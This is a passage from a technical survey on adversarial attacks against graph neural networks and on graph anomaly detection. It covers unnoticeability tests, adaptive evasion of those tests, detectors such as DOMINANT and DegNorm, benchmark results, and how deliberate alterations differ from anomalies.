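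Nettack's other test concerns features that are either present or absent, such as the words in a paper. A word that suddenly appears beside words it has never accompanied would look odd, so the attacker may add feature $i$ to node $u$ only if

$$\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma.$$

$S_u$ is the set of features that $u$ already has, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ occur together anywhere in the data, and $d_j$ is the number of features that occur with $j$. The threshold $\sigma$ is half the highest value the left side could reach. Suppose a paper contains only two words, "neuron", which occurs with 4 other words, and "result", which occurs with 10. The highest possible value is $(1/4 + 1/10)/2 = 0.175$, so the threshold is 0.0875. A new word that has occurred with "neuron" but not "result" reaches 0.125 and passes, while one that has occurred with "result" but not "neuron"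 reaches 0.05 and fails. Occurring with a common word therefore adds little to the value. Deleting a feature needs no test, because it creates no new combination.

If the nodes carry readable text, people can judge that part of the graph. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) asks human raters about the altered texts and also measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. On Cora, texts altered by the paper's own attack had a perplexity of 197, against 498 to 638 for three other attacks, but the human ratings differed much less, from 3.25 to 3.57. For the edges, the paper uses plots of degrees and homophily. It concludes from the degree plot that the global topology is "statistically indistinguishable" from the original, but a degree distribution cannot establish this, as the swap at $v$ shows.

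### Clustering coefficients

A node's local clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked by an edge. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) added it to the degree test because its attack links nodes that are far apart and have few edges, which should disturb both quantities. The attack uses only the graph's structure, not features or labels.

They compare the two graphs with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which assumes no power law. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

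$$D = \max_x |F_G(x) - F_{G'}(x)|,$$

where $F_G(x)$ is the share of nodes in $G$ whose value is at most $x$. An attack counts as unnoticeable if neither the degrees nor the clustering coefficients differ significantly at the 5% level. For two graphs with $n$ nodes each, significance requires $D$ to reach about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. With the 2,485 nodes of their version of Cora this is 0.039, so about 96 more nodes must cross a given degree in one direction than in the other before the test registers anything.

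For each attack, the table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora after 5% of the edges were altered, and the largest share of altered edges at which the attack still passed both tests. Without an attack, the accuracy was 83.4%. The Structack row shows the least noticeable of its best variants.

| Attack | Accuracy on Cora at 5% | Largest share that passed: Cora | Political blogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
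| Random edges | 80.6 | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| DICE | 80.1 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Metattack | 76.8 | 1% | 0.4% | not run |
| PGD | 75.2 | 7.5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Structack | 78.8 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Structack and Metattack both fail the tests on Cora at the 5% budget used to measure the damage, so their accuracy figures come from attacks that are noticeable by Hussain and colleagues' own definition. PGD does more damage and still passes, but it has access to the model's parameters.

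All these tests compare the altered graph with a clean copy. Hussain and colleagues concede that this is impractical for a network that constantly gains and loses edges. For example, a payment network differs from last month's version even if nobody has attacked it. They suggest using timestamped edges or models of natural growth to address this.

### Homophily in node injection

Degree tests say little about an attacker who adds new nodes and chooses their features. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, measure how well each node fits its surroundings:

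$$h_u = \text{sim}\Big(X_u,\; \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\, X_j\Big),$$

where sim is usually the cosine similarity. This homophily score needs no labels. Chen and colleagues prove for a linearised GNN that optimising an injected node's features makes it less and less similar to its target. In real data, the injected nodes form a conspicuous tail of low scores that the original distribution lacks. A defence that cuts edges between dissimilar nodes, as GNNGuard does, removes most of the harm.

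They therefore define an attack as homophily-unnoticeable if the distribution of $h_u$ shifts by no more than a set amount. They could not impose this as a fixed rule, because discarding every edge that broke it would have discarded all the injected edges. Instead the attacker maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|V_I|} \sum_{u \in V_I} h_u,$$

where $V_I$ is the set of injected nodes and $\lambda$ sets how much their homophily counts. In the small model the two aims exclude each other, since only a node with a negative value can push $v$'s score below zero, and such a node has the opposite sign to $v$. With hundreds of features, an injected node can resemble its target in most of them and mislead the model through the rest.

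Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence in each case. On Cora, this was 85.7% without an attack, 83.1% under PGD injection, and 52.6% once PGD included the homophily term, which was below the 61.8% reached by a network that ignored the edges. On ogbn-arxiv, the term lowered the best defence's accuracy from 68.2% to 55.4%. The term helped the attack less against models that also used layer normalisation and training on attacked graphs, the best of which still had 78.0% accuracy on Cora. Against an undefended GCN, the attack weakened somewhat as $\lambda$ grew.

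Gosch and colleagues note from the same experiments that the measure suits injection better than edits to existing edges, because such edits barely shift the distribution of $h_u$. Later work also uses the measure to evaluate poisoning. *Devil's Hand* (2025), for example, compares the homophily of nodes and of single edges before and after its attack.

### How cheaply an attacker can pass the tests

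In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the attacker knows which of four tests the defender will run: the likelihood-ratio test on degrees, or a KS test on degrees, clustering coefficients or node homophily. Their adaptive attacker first uses PGD to generate four times as many candidate edges as the budget allows. It then adds edges from this set one at a time, each time choosing the edge that keeps the test's score lowest.

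On Cora, with budgets from 4% to 20% of the edges, this cut the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four tests. The attack's effect on accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, and for the clustering and likelihood-ratio tests it rose slightly. Many different sets of edges must do about equal harm, so the attacker can pick one that leaves a summary statistic unchanged.

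The tests also missed large attacks. Scores stayed near zero until the attacker had added 5% to 12% of the edges, and no test found a significant difference until the share exceeded 10%, or more than 500 edges. Hussain and colleagues' tests detected ordinary PGD at 10% on a slightly smaller version of Cora, so an attacker who designs the attack to evade the test can make somewhat more changes before being detected. For the likelihood-ratio test, the 10% figure assumes the conventional 5% significance level. Nettack uses a far lower threshold, which an attack would reach sooner.

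Jo and colleagues conclude that a useful measure must force the attacker to give up damage in exchange for stealth, and must respond to small attacks. Their proposal, HideNSeek, rests on a learned edge scorer called LEO, which estimates how likely each edge is to be genuine:

$$f(u,v) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} a_k(u,v)\, s_k(u,v).$$

The three scores $s_k$ come from a standard GNN, a GNN that first infers and then uses a new set of edges, and the direct similarity of the two nodes. The weights $a_k$ are learned separately for each pair and sum to 1. For training, LEO treats the edges in the altered graph as genuine and an equal number of random unconnected pairs as false. Because the attacker added some of the edges treated as genuine, each round of training leaves out the edges with the lowest scores. HideNSeek is the AUC of LEO's scores, the probability that LEO gives a random attack edge a lower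 score than a random genuine one.

Jo and colleagues compared LEO with eleven other scorers on six graphs and five attacks, with 10% of edges attacked. LEO had the highest AUC in 23 of the 28 cases they could run. The table shows four cases and some of the competitors. The degree and clustering models are logistic regressions on the statistics the older tests use, and SVD scores edges by how well they fit a simplified version of the adjacency matrix.

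| Scorer | Cora, Metattack | Cora, PGD | Squirrel, Metattack | Squirrel, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEO | 0.894 | 0.874 | 0.970 | 0.926 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.840 | 0.809 | 0.454 | 0.524 |
| SVD | 0.691 | 0.799 | 0.972 | 0.943 |
| Degree model | 0.549 | 0.738 | 0.969 | 0.951 |
| Clustering model | 0.644 | 0.630 | 0.970 | 0.955 |
| GNNGuard | 0.762 | 0.738 | 0.919 | 0.911 |

Feature similarity works on the homophilous citation network but does no better than chance on the heterophilous Squirrel network. Other methods did better than LEO in five cases, three of them under PGD, and the plain clustering model outperformed it on Squirrel. Simple statistics can therefore work well against an attacker who does not try to preserve them.

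Even at a high AUC of 0.874, an average of about 665 of Cora's 5,278 genuine edges look more suspicious than a given attack edge, and there are only about 528 attack edges to find. The AUC doesn't fall merely because attack edges are rare, which helps to explain why HideNSeek gives high values even when the attacker has added only 2% of the edges. The AUC also comes with no false-alarm rate that an owner could use to decide when to act. Computing it requires knowing which edges the attacker added, so it suits researchers who evaluate an attack. An owner without a clean copy of the graph could use only LEO's scores.

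Adaptive attackers also reduced HideNSeek's score, but by less. From Jo and colleagues' figures, the reduction works out at about 28% to 85% smaller than for the best older test, depending on the graph. The attacker could choose only the order in which to add a fixed set of PGD edges, because generating new edges for every budget took too long. An attacker who optimised edges against LEO from the start might reduce the score further.

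The main experiments cover only edges. In a smaller test on Cora, Jo and colleagues replaced LEO with a network that scores individual features, and compared this network with a score derived from Nettack's co-occurrence test. For Metattack's feature changes, the learned scorer had an AUC of about 0.94, while the co-occurrence score had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77. Against another attack, the co-occurrence score's AUC was only 0.52 to 0.63.

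Some evidence from graph foundation models suggests that the trade-off Jo and colleagues want can exist. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) checks whether an input's internal representation lies in an unusually dense or sparse region compared with clean inputs. On the model GFT, the detection AUC stayed near 0.87 however much weight the attacker gave to evasion. On the model GraphAny, the attacker could evade detection, but the attack became weaker.

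### When a small edit changes the right answer

All these definitions compare graphs and leave open whether the correct prediction is still the same. Gosch and colleagues make this a condition. Let $f$ be the model under attack and $g$ a reference classifier that gives the right answer for a node. An altered graph $G'$ is adversarial only if

$$f(G) = g(G), \quad g(G') = g(G) \quad \text{and} \quad f(G') \neq g(G').$$

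If the output of $g$ changes and the output of $f$ does not, they call $f$ over-robust, because it keeps a prediction that is no longer right.

To obtain such a $g$, they generated graphs from the contextual stochastic block model. Each node receives one of two classes at random. Its features scatter around the mean of its class, and the two means lie $K$ standard deviations apart. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% otherwise, values chosen to match Cora. Since the distribution that generates the graphs is known, Bayes' rule gives the most likely class of a new node exactly, and no classifier can do better on average.

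By the same calculation, whether the earlier attack on $v$ causes an error depends on how widely the values scatter within each class. Suppose the values in the two classes scatter around +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so $K = 2$. The value 0.5 then favours the positive class by $e^{1} = 2.7$ to 1. Each neighbour of known class shifts the odds by a factor of $0.63/0.15 = 4.2$, and $v$'s two original neighbours cancel out. One new edge to a −1 node changes the odds to $2.7/4.2 = 0.65$, so the negative class is now more likely and the flip is not an error. With a standard deviation of 0.5, $K$ is 4 and $v$'s value alone gives odds of 55 to 1. After the edit, the odds are still 13 to 1 for the positive class, so the flip is an error.

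Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs of 1,000 nodes for each $K$, sampled 1,000 new nodes for each graph, and connected every new node to nodes of the other class. The table shows the percentage of new nodes whose most likely class changed.

| Added edges | $K = 1$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 5.1 |
| As many as the node had | 55.4 | 39.6 | 9.0 |
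| Two more than the node had | 99.4 | 80.5 | 24.8 |
| *Best accuracy from features alone* | *68.4* | *83.4* | *97.5* |

The 2018 Nettack experiments let an attacker make as many changes as the target node's degree plus two. On synthetic graphs where edges matter, a perfect classifier would also change its answer for most targets at that budget, so a high success rate does not prove that the model is fragile. The same budget also allows truly adversarial changes, which fool the model without changing the correct answer. Requiring the changes to preserve the degree distribution made no difference to over-robustness, in which a model keeps its answer even though the correct one has changed.

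Over-robustness was common in every GNN tested. When a weak attack added edges to the most similar nodes of the other class, at $K = 0.5$ and with as many edits as the node had edges, 30% of a GCN's measured robustness lay beyond the point where the right answer changed. Under Nettack, the share was 11%. Rankings of models by robustness stayed the same under strong attacks but could change considerably under weak ones.

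"The right answer" here means the most likely class given the graph, which may differ from the true class. A paper keeps its topic if someone adds false citations, and a fraudulent account remains fraudulent whatever payments it makes. Such edits destroy evidence of the true class and make the new prediction wrong, but no classifier that treats every edge as genuine could avoid the error.

Nobody knows exactly how a real graph was generated, so nobody can compute its reference classifier. Jo and colleagues name this as the obstacle to using the approach in practice. Gosch and colleagues offer indirect evidence from Cora-ML, where the median node with a single edge kept its predicted class even after they added more than ten edges to nodes of one other class. They conjecture that the most robust of these predictions are over-robust. However, Cora-ML has 2,879 word features per paper, and if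 these features alone nearly determine the topic, as at $K = 4$, the GCN's unchanged prediction may be correct.

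## Anomalies in graph data and how they are detected

Tests of unnoticeability usually compare an altered graph with its clean original, which few owners have. An owner with a single graph can instead use anomaly detection, which looks for parts of the graph that do not fit with the rest. Akoglu, Tong and Koutra (2014), in *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description*, require an anomaly to be both rare and different from its reference population. They concede that no single definition exists, because an object is only unusual relative to some context. They also cite Douglas Hawkins's 1980 description of an outlier as an observation so different from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it.

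### The reference population

The reference population depends on the kind of object. A payment is an edge, and it may look odd only when compared with earlier payments. A money-laundering ring is a subgraph, and it is compared with other groups of traders in the network. The number of possible groups can be very large, since even Cora's 2,708 nodes contain more than $10^{39}$ sets of 15. In a collection of molecules, a whole molecule can be anomalous compared with the others. *A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection* (2025) finds relatively few public benchmarks for subgraphs. Most of the research below concerns nodes.

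The reference population for a node can be the whole graph or just its neighbours. Suppose half the nodes in the small averaging model have the value −1 and half have +1, and node $r$ has the value −1 and three neighbours at +1. Node $r$ is ordinary compared with the whole graph but anomalous compared with its neighbours. *Spectral Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection in Attributed Networks* (2019) calls a node with features that are rare in the whole graph a global anomaly, and a node like $r$ a community anomaly. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2022), in *BOND*, a benchmark of anomaly detectors, call the second kind contextual. They leave out global anomalies because a detector that ignores the edges can find them.

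### Structural and contextual anomalies

Liu and colleagues define structural anomalies as densely connected nodes in a graph whose regular nodes are sparsely connected. Fraudsters who frequently collude can form a dense group like this, but so can members of a savings club who all pay one another. The edges alone do not distinguish the two groups.

Contextual anomalies are nodes whose features differ significantly from their neighbours'. One example is a network device compromised by criminals. *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an innocent example, a football player whose contacts are all music teachers.

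Papers define anomalies differently. Huang and colleagues define a structural anomaly as a node whose neighbours come from different communities, so a celebrity with hundreds of friends in one circle does not qualify. Some authors also count isolated nodes as anomalies, which *BOND* omits. Real anomalies may fit neither type, especially if fraudsters choose their connections to blend in.

### DOMINANT: compress, reconstruct, compare

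*Deep Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced DOMINANT, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. DOMINANT needs no labels and remains a standard point of comparison. Researchers have since also used it to search for backdoor triggers.

A GCN first turns the adjacency matrix $A$ and the features $X$ into a short representation $z_i$ for each node. In Liu's *Source code for pygod.detector.dominant*, a widely available implementation, each $z_i$ has 64 numbers by default, whereas a paper in Cora has 1,433 features. Two decoders then work from these representations. The structure decoder estimates the probability of an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ as

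$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}(z_i^\top z_j),$$

where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The feature decoder, another GCN, produces an estimate $\hat{X}$ of all the features. The score of node $i$ is the weighted sum of its two errors,

$$s_i = \alpha\,\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert a_i - \hat{a}_i \rVert_2,$$

where $x_i$ and $a_i$ are the node's rows in $X$ and $A$. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all nodes, and the nodes with the highest scores afterwards are the suspected anomalies. (Liu's code uses mean squared errors instead of these norms.)

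The representations are too short to store every detail, so training favours patterns that many nodes share. *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023) adds that normal nodes tend to be consistent with their neighbours, which makes them easier to reconstruct. The effect can be seen by replacing the feature decoder with a crude substitute that predicts each node's value as the average over the node and its neighbours. For $r$ it predicts $(-1 + 3)/4 = 0.5$, an error of 1.5. For $v$, whose value is 0.5, it predicts 0.167, an error of only 0.333. The averaging also spreads some of the error to normal nodes. If one of $r$'s neighbours has two other neighbours at +1, the prediction for it is $(1 + 1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0.5$, which is 0.5 too low.

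The structure error depends partly on degree. Suppose that a node belongs to a group of 15 otherwise unrelated nodes that are all connected to each other, and that the decoder gives each of its 14 edges a probability of 0.5. These edges add $14 \times 0.25 = 3.5$ to the squared error. An ordinary node with 56 edges, each predicted at 0.75, adds the same amount, $56 \times 0.0625 = 3.5$.

DOMINANT also requires its user to choose two values that are hard to set without labels, the weight $\alpha$ and the threshold. According to *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025), the original experiments used labels to pick an $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.8 for each dataset. Liu's code sets the threshold from the expected share of anomalies, which is 10% by default, so on Cora it would flag about 271 nodes even if none were anomalous.

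### Detection from two simple statistics

Huang and colleagues built a much simpler detector, DegNorm, from a node's degree and the norm of its features:

$$s_i = \frac{d_i - \mu_d}{\sigma_d} + \frac{\lVert x_i \rVert_2 - \mu_x}{\sigma_x}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each quantity over all nodes. DegNorm has no parameters to train and never compares a node with its neighbours. The table shows each detector's AUC, in percent, for ranking anomalies above normal nodes. Weibo, a social network, has organic anomalies, but researchers injected the anomalies in the other four datasets.

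| Detector | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Flickr | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINANT | 81.3 | 82.5 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 92.5 |
| DegNorm | 89.3 | 93.9 | 90.7 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| VGOD | 95.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 87.7 | 97.7 |

DegNorm beats DOMINANT on all four injected datasets, even though Huang and colleagues stopped training DOMINANT on them when its AUC peaked. DOMINANT's figure for Weibo, taken from *BOND*, is its best over several settings. Its average over those settings was 85.0%, below DegNorm's.

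VGOD, Huang and colleagues' own method, combines feature reconstruction with a measure of how much a node's neighbours differ from each other. In the small model, $v$'s neighbours have a variance of 1 and $r$'s have a variance of 0, so the variance term would pick out $v$. The reconstruction term would pick out $r$.

### Detection with labels

A supervised detector learns from examples that someone has marked as anomalous or normal. Perosino, Di Chiara and Seba (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, test two such detectors, XGBGraph and RFGraph, which apply ensembles of decision trees to a table with one row per node. The table is

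$$\Phi = [\,X \;\|\; PX \;\|\; P^2X\,],$$

where $P$ averages over a node's neighbours and $\|$ places the columns side by side. Each row therefore contains the node's own features, the average of its neighbours' features, and that average taken one step further out. For $r$ the first two entries are −1 and +1, and for $v$ they are 0.5 and 0. From 20 labelled anomalies and 80 labelled normal nodes, the trees learn which combinations indicate an anomaly.

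With enough suitable labels, such a detector can learn that the football player is harmless and the hacked device is not. DOMINANT, by contrast, scores both by how badly it reconstructs them. But labels are expensive and can be unreliable. Akoglu and colleagues report that experienced radiologists contradict themselves 20% of the time when they see the same X-ray twice, and that fraudsters change their methods as they learn how detectors work.

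### How researchers plant anomalies, and what gives them away

Because labels are expensive, many studies start with a graph that has no known anomalies and plant some. For structural anomalies, researchers usually pick 15 random nodes and connect every pair, forming a clique. For contextual anomalies, they usually pick a node, draw 50 others at random, and replace the node's features with those of the drawn node whose features are farthest from its own. Huang and colleagues planted 75 anomalies of each type in Cora.

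Both parts leave a trace that has little to do with the definitions. Every member of a clique has at least 14 edges, while the average node in Cora has about four. The trace of the feature swap is less obvious. For a target with features $t$ and a candidate with features $s$, the squared distance is

$$\lVert s - t \rVert^2 = \lVert s \rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert s \rVert\,\lVert t \rVert \cos\theta + \lVert t \rVert^2,$$

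where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Once $\lVert s \rVert$ exceeds $\lVert t \rVert \cos\theta$, the distance grows with the candidate's norm, so the recipe favours candidates with large norms. Suppose the target is a paper with 10 words from the vocabulary. A paper with 10 entirely different words has a squared distance of 20. A paper with 30 words, five of them shared with the target, has a squared distance of $30 + 10 - 2 \times 5 = 30$, so the recipe prefers it even though it has more in common with the target.

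Huang and colleagues found that the feature norm alone detects the swaps with an AUC of nearly 98% on all four of their injected datasets. In *Three Revisits to Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection*, Gu and Zou (2024) obtained AUCs of 90% to 99% with the same method on nine datasets, and 83% to 97% for cliques using degree alone. Scaling all feature vectors to the same norm lowered the AUC of every detector that had done well on the swaps, usually by a lot.

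The performance of supervised detectors also depends on how the anomalies are planted. Perosino and colleagues planted swaps in nine graphs and varied only the number of candidates. The table gives the AUPRC in percent, which is the share of true anomalies among the flagged nodes, averaged over all flagging thresholds. Random scores would give about 2.4%, the share of swapped nodes. The second column shows how many times better than random scores the norm alone does.

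| Candidates per swap | Norm alone, relative to chance | XGBGraph | RFGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 12.6 |

With one candidate, the swapped node receives the features of a random other node, which often clash with its surroundings, yet both detectors score close to chance. Adding candidates increases both the clash and the norm, so one cannot tell from the table which of the two the detectors use. Perosino and colleagues therefore also drew the 50 candidates from nodes with nearly the same norm as the target. Every detector they tested then fell to chance on three graphs with word features, and scored lower but still above chance on the other six graphs. Much of the detectors' success on the standard swaps therefore comes from the norm, though on some graphs they also pick up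 something else.

Structural detection depends less on the trace. Huang and colleagues planted anomalies differently, replacing all of a node's neighbours with nodes from other communities so that its degree stayed the same. DOMINANT still reached an AUC of 77% to 92%, and the variance part of VGOD reached 86% to 96%. Gu and Zou adapted DICE, the random attack used as a baseline for Metattack, to plant nodes with misplaced edges but a normal degree. Scoring these nodes by degree or norm did no better than chance, and many detectors did noticeably worse on them than on the usual cliques and swaps.

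### BOND: injected against organic anomalies

*BOND* was the first broad test of whether detectors that find injected anomalies also find organic ones. Liu and colleagues ran 14 methods on nine real datasets, three with injected anomalies and six with organic ones. Because unsupervised detectors can't be tuned without labels, they averaged each method's AUC over a range of settings. The table shows five of the methods. AnomalyDAE is a variant of DOMINANT that adds attention, and Radar is an older method based on matrix factorisation. MLPAE (an autoencoder) and isolation forest ignore the edges.

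| Method | Cora (injected) | Amazon (injected) | Flickr (injected) | Weibo | Reddit | Disney | Books | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINANT | 82.7 | 81.3 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 50.1 | 73.1 |
| AnomalyDAE | 83.4 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 91.5 | 55.7 | 48.8 | 62.2 | 54.3 |
| Radar | 65.0 | 71.8 | out of memory | 98.9 | 54.9 | 51.8 | 52.8 | 80.8 |
| MLPAE | 70.9 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 42.5 | 73.1 |
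| Isolation forest | 64.4 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 53.5 | 45.2 | 57.6 | 43.0 | 40.1 |

DOMINANT averages 80.7% on the injected datasets and 62.3% on these five organic ones, or 56.6% without Weibo. It ran out of memory on the sixth organic dataset, DGraph, which has 3.7 million nodes and so about $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ entries in its adjacency matrix. Isolation forest did best of the few methods that finished on DGraph, reaching 60.9%. The results on Enron and Disney are also very uncertain, because Enron contains only five anomalies and Disney six.

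Anomalies are easier to detect in Weibo because they happen to match both definitions. Their average clustering coefficient is 0.400, against 0.301 for normal nodes, and their average similarity to their neighbours is 0.004, against 0.993. On Reddit and DGraph, anomalies and normal nodes hardly differ on either measure, so looking for dense groups and nodes unlike their neighbours reveals few anomalies. Training on labels helps on these two datasets. Liu and colleagues cite supervised results of 74.6% on Reddit and 79.2% on DGraph, while the best unsupervised method under its best settings reached 60.4% and 62.0%.

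On Cora, DOMINANT's structure decoder improved detection of structural anomalies but worsened detection of contextual ones. GCNAE, which is DOMINANT without that decoder, had an AUC of 52.5% on structural anomalies, compared with 93.0% for DOMINANT. On contextual anomalies, GCNAE had an AUC of 88.9%, compared with 71.9% for DOMINANT. No method reached 85% for both types on all three datasets with injected anomalies.

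The same results contain another sign of the norm trace. MLPAE detected the injected contextual anomalies without using any edges, with an AUC of 88.9% on Cora, 94.4% on Flickr and 98.6% on Amazon. Detecting them should require the edges, because a contextual anomaly is by definition a node that does not fit its neighbours.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use the injection recipe. *Generalist Graph Anomaly Detection via Prototype-Based Distillation* (2026) plants cliques and farthest-candidate swaps in six datasets. *Towards Multiple Missing Values-resistant Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses four injected datasets and three organic ones. *Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection via Multi-Hypersphere Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2025) uses four injected datasets and six organic ones, and includes degree alone as a baseline. For graphs that change over time,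 *Online Test-Time Adaptation for Generalizable Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) plants edges between previously unconnected nodes. This could reward a detector merely for noticing that two nodes have no neighbors in common.

Newer benchmarks examine conditions that *BOND* left out. *GAD in the Wild* (2026) varies how rare the anomalies are and removes some node features, which are often missing in real data. Perosino and colleagues focus on how organic anomalies differ from injected ones, using eight datasets with organic anomalies and nine with injected anomalies. The table gives the average AUPRC in percent with 20 labelled anomalies and 80 labelled normal nodes. TFM4GAD feeds a table of graph features to a model pretrained on tabular data. BWGNN and SpaceGNN are GNNs designed for anomaly detection.

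| Detector | Organic (8 datasets) | Injected (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| TFM4GAD | 46.3 | 32.5 |
| XGBGraph | 41.9 | 20.7 |
| RFGraph | 41.5 | 25.8 |
| SpaceGNN | 40.1 | 16.7 |
| BWGNN | 37.9 | 22.8 |

Organic anomalies look easier to detect here, the opposite of the result in *BOND*. The results do not contradict each other, because these detectors use labels and AUPRC rises with the share of anomalies in a dataset. The two columns are therefore not directly comparable, and comparisons within a column are safer. On the injected datasets, the feature norm alone scores 25.6% without any labels, more than either GNN and about as much as RFGraph. The trees alone do not make full use of this signal. XGBGraph gained 8.1 points when Perosino and colleagues added degree and norm as two extra feature columns.

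They mainly asked whether enlarging the training set with altered copies of the labelled anomalies helps. One such method, ROSE, which adds random noise to the copies, raised XGBGraph's score by 5.2 points on the injected datasets and by 0.9 on the organic ones, a gain not distinguishable from zero. Testing ROSE only on injected anomalies would therefore have shown an improvement that may not carry over to real ones. It is unclear why the gains differed. Part of the difference may come from the graphs themselves, because when Perosino and colleagues planted anomalies in five of the organic graphs, XGBGraph's gain on the planted anomalies was not measurably larger than its gain on the organic anomalies of the same graphs. On each organic dataset, the choice of 100 nodes to label accounted for 53% to 79% of the variation in scores, and the choice of training method for only 3% to 16%.

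## How a deliberate alteration differs from an anomaly

An unaltered node can have a higher anomaly score than an attacked one. The crude decoder used earlier to illustrate DOMINANT predicts each node's value as the average over the node and its neighbours. Its error is 1.5 for the unaltered node $r$. For $v$, after an evasion attacker has connected it to a second −1 node, the prediction is −0.125 and the error is 0.625. A threshold of 1 flags $r$ but not $v$, and any threshold low enough to flag $v$ also flags $r$. A better decoder might reverse the order, but it would still measure how unusual a node is, not whether someone has altered it.

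### An original graph or a reference population

Attack studies define a perturbation by comparing an altered graph with the original. Sun and colleagues describe adversarial samples as modifications of an original graph. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) likewise derives the attacked graph from a clean one by changing a limited number of edges, and counts the cases that a classifier trained on clean data gets wrong. This definition requires both graphs, to count the changes, and the model, to check whether those changes cause wrong predictions.

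The definition of an anomaly requires only an item $x$, a population $P$ and a score $s(x; P)$ that exceeds some threshold. It doesn't require an earlier version of the item or a classifier that mislabels it.

The two properties therefore depend on different things. If thousands of new accounts with contacts like $r$'s join the network, $r$ stops being anomalous although nothing about $r$ has changed. The added edge at $v$ remains an alteration whatever other nodes do. If the owner replaces the GNN with a classifier that ignores edges, the added edge no longer causes a wrong prediction, but $v$ is as unusual as before.

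Hawkins's definition of an outlier seems to connect deliberate alterations with anomalies, because it mentions the suspicion that a different mechanism produced the observation. An attack is a different mechanism, but so is a typing error or an epidemic, and the definition does not require the suspicion to be correct. Akoglu and colleagues list network intrusions alongside network failures, and insurance fraud alongside errors in insurance claims, as things that anomaly detection can find. They add that most methods do not explain why an item is anomalous.

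Some research nevertheless uses anomalies as a proxy for deliberate alterations. *GraphSAC* (2019) distinguishes "adversarially perturbed" from "simply anomalous" data but then sets out to detect anomalous nodes. Liu and colleagues name defence against adversarial attacks as one use of outlier detection. *GraphMU* (2024) repairs attacked models by machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a trained model. If the owner knows which nodes and edges the attacker changed, the repair starts from those. Otherwise, GraphMU runs detectors such as BWGNN and treats everything they flag as poisoned. With the crude decoder and a threshold of 1, this procedure would unlearn the honest node $r$ and keep the edge that the attacker added to $v$.

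### Four combinations, and a third question

Citation networks are standard test data for attacks, and people have also tampered with real citation data. A "sneaked" reference appears in the metadata that a publisher registers for an article but not in the article itself. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) documented at least 80,205 sneaked references in 2,782 records from one journal. All of them cite the same journal, and a single article received 6,059. The metadata go to Crossref, a registry that supplies many citation databases, so a false reference can become an edge in a citation graph. These references are deliberate alterations but not adversarial perturbations, because whoever added them presumably wanted to raise citation counts, not to fool a GNN.

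Citations can illustrate every combination of altered or not with unusual or not:

| | Ordinary | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Not altered | A paper on neural networks cites other papers on neural networks | A paper on neural networks cites mostly work on music teaching, because it describes software for music teachers |
| Altered | The metadata contain one false reference, to a paper on the same topic | The metadata of many articles contain thousands of false references to one paper |

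The case was discovered through the bottom right cell. In July 2024, a reader noticed that an article from April already had 237 citations. Hardly anyone would have noticed one false reference to a paper on the same topic.

Whether a record is unusual depends on which records it is compared with. Nearly nine in ten of the journal's records that Besançon and colleagues could check contained false references, so a detector that compared records only within that journal might have flagged those without false references.

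An item in any of the four cells may or may not change a prediction. In the small model, a new edge from $v$ to a −1 node flips the prediction, while a new edge to a +1 node raises the score to $(0.5 + 1 - 1 + 1)/4 = 0.375$ and leaves the prediction unchanged. A clique planted among nodes that all have the value +1 and only +1 neighbours is altered and unusual, but every member still scores 1. Nobody has altered $r$, whose three neighbours give it a score of $(-1 + 3)/4 = 0.5$. If $r$ belongs to the negative class, its unaltered edges cause the error. An ordinary, unaltered node can also be misclassified, because no classifier is perfect.

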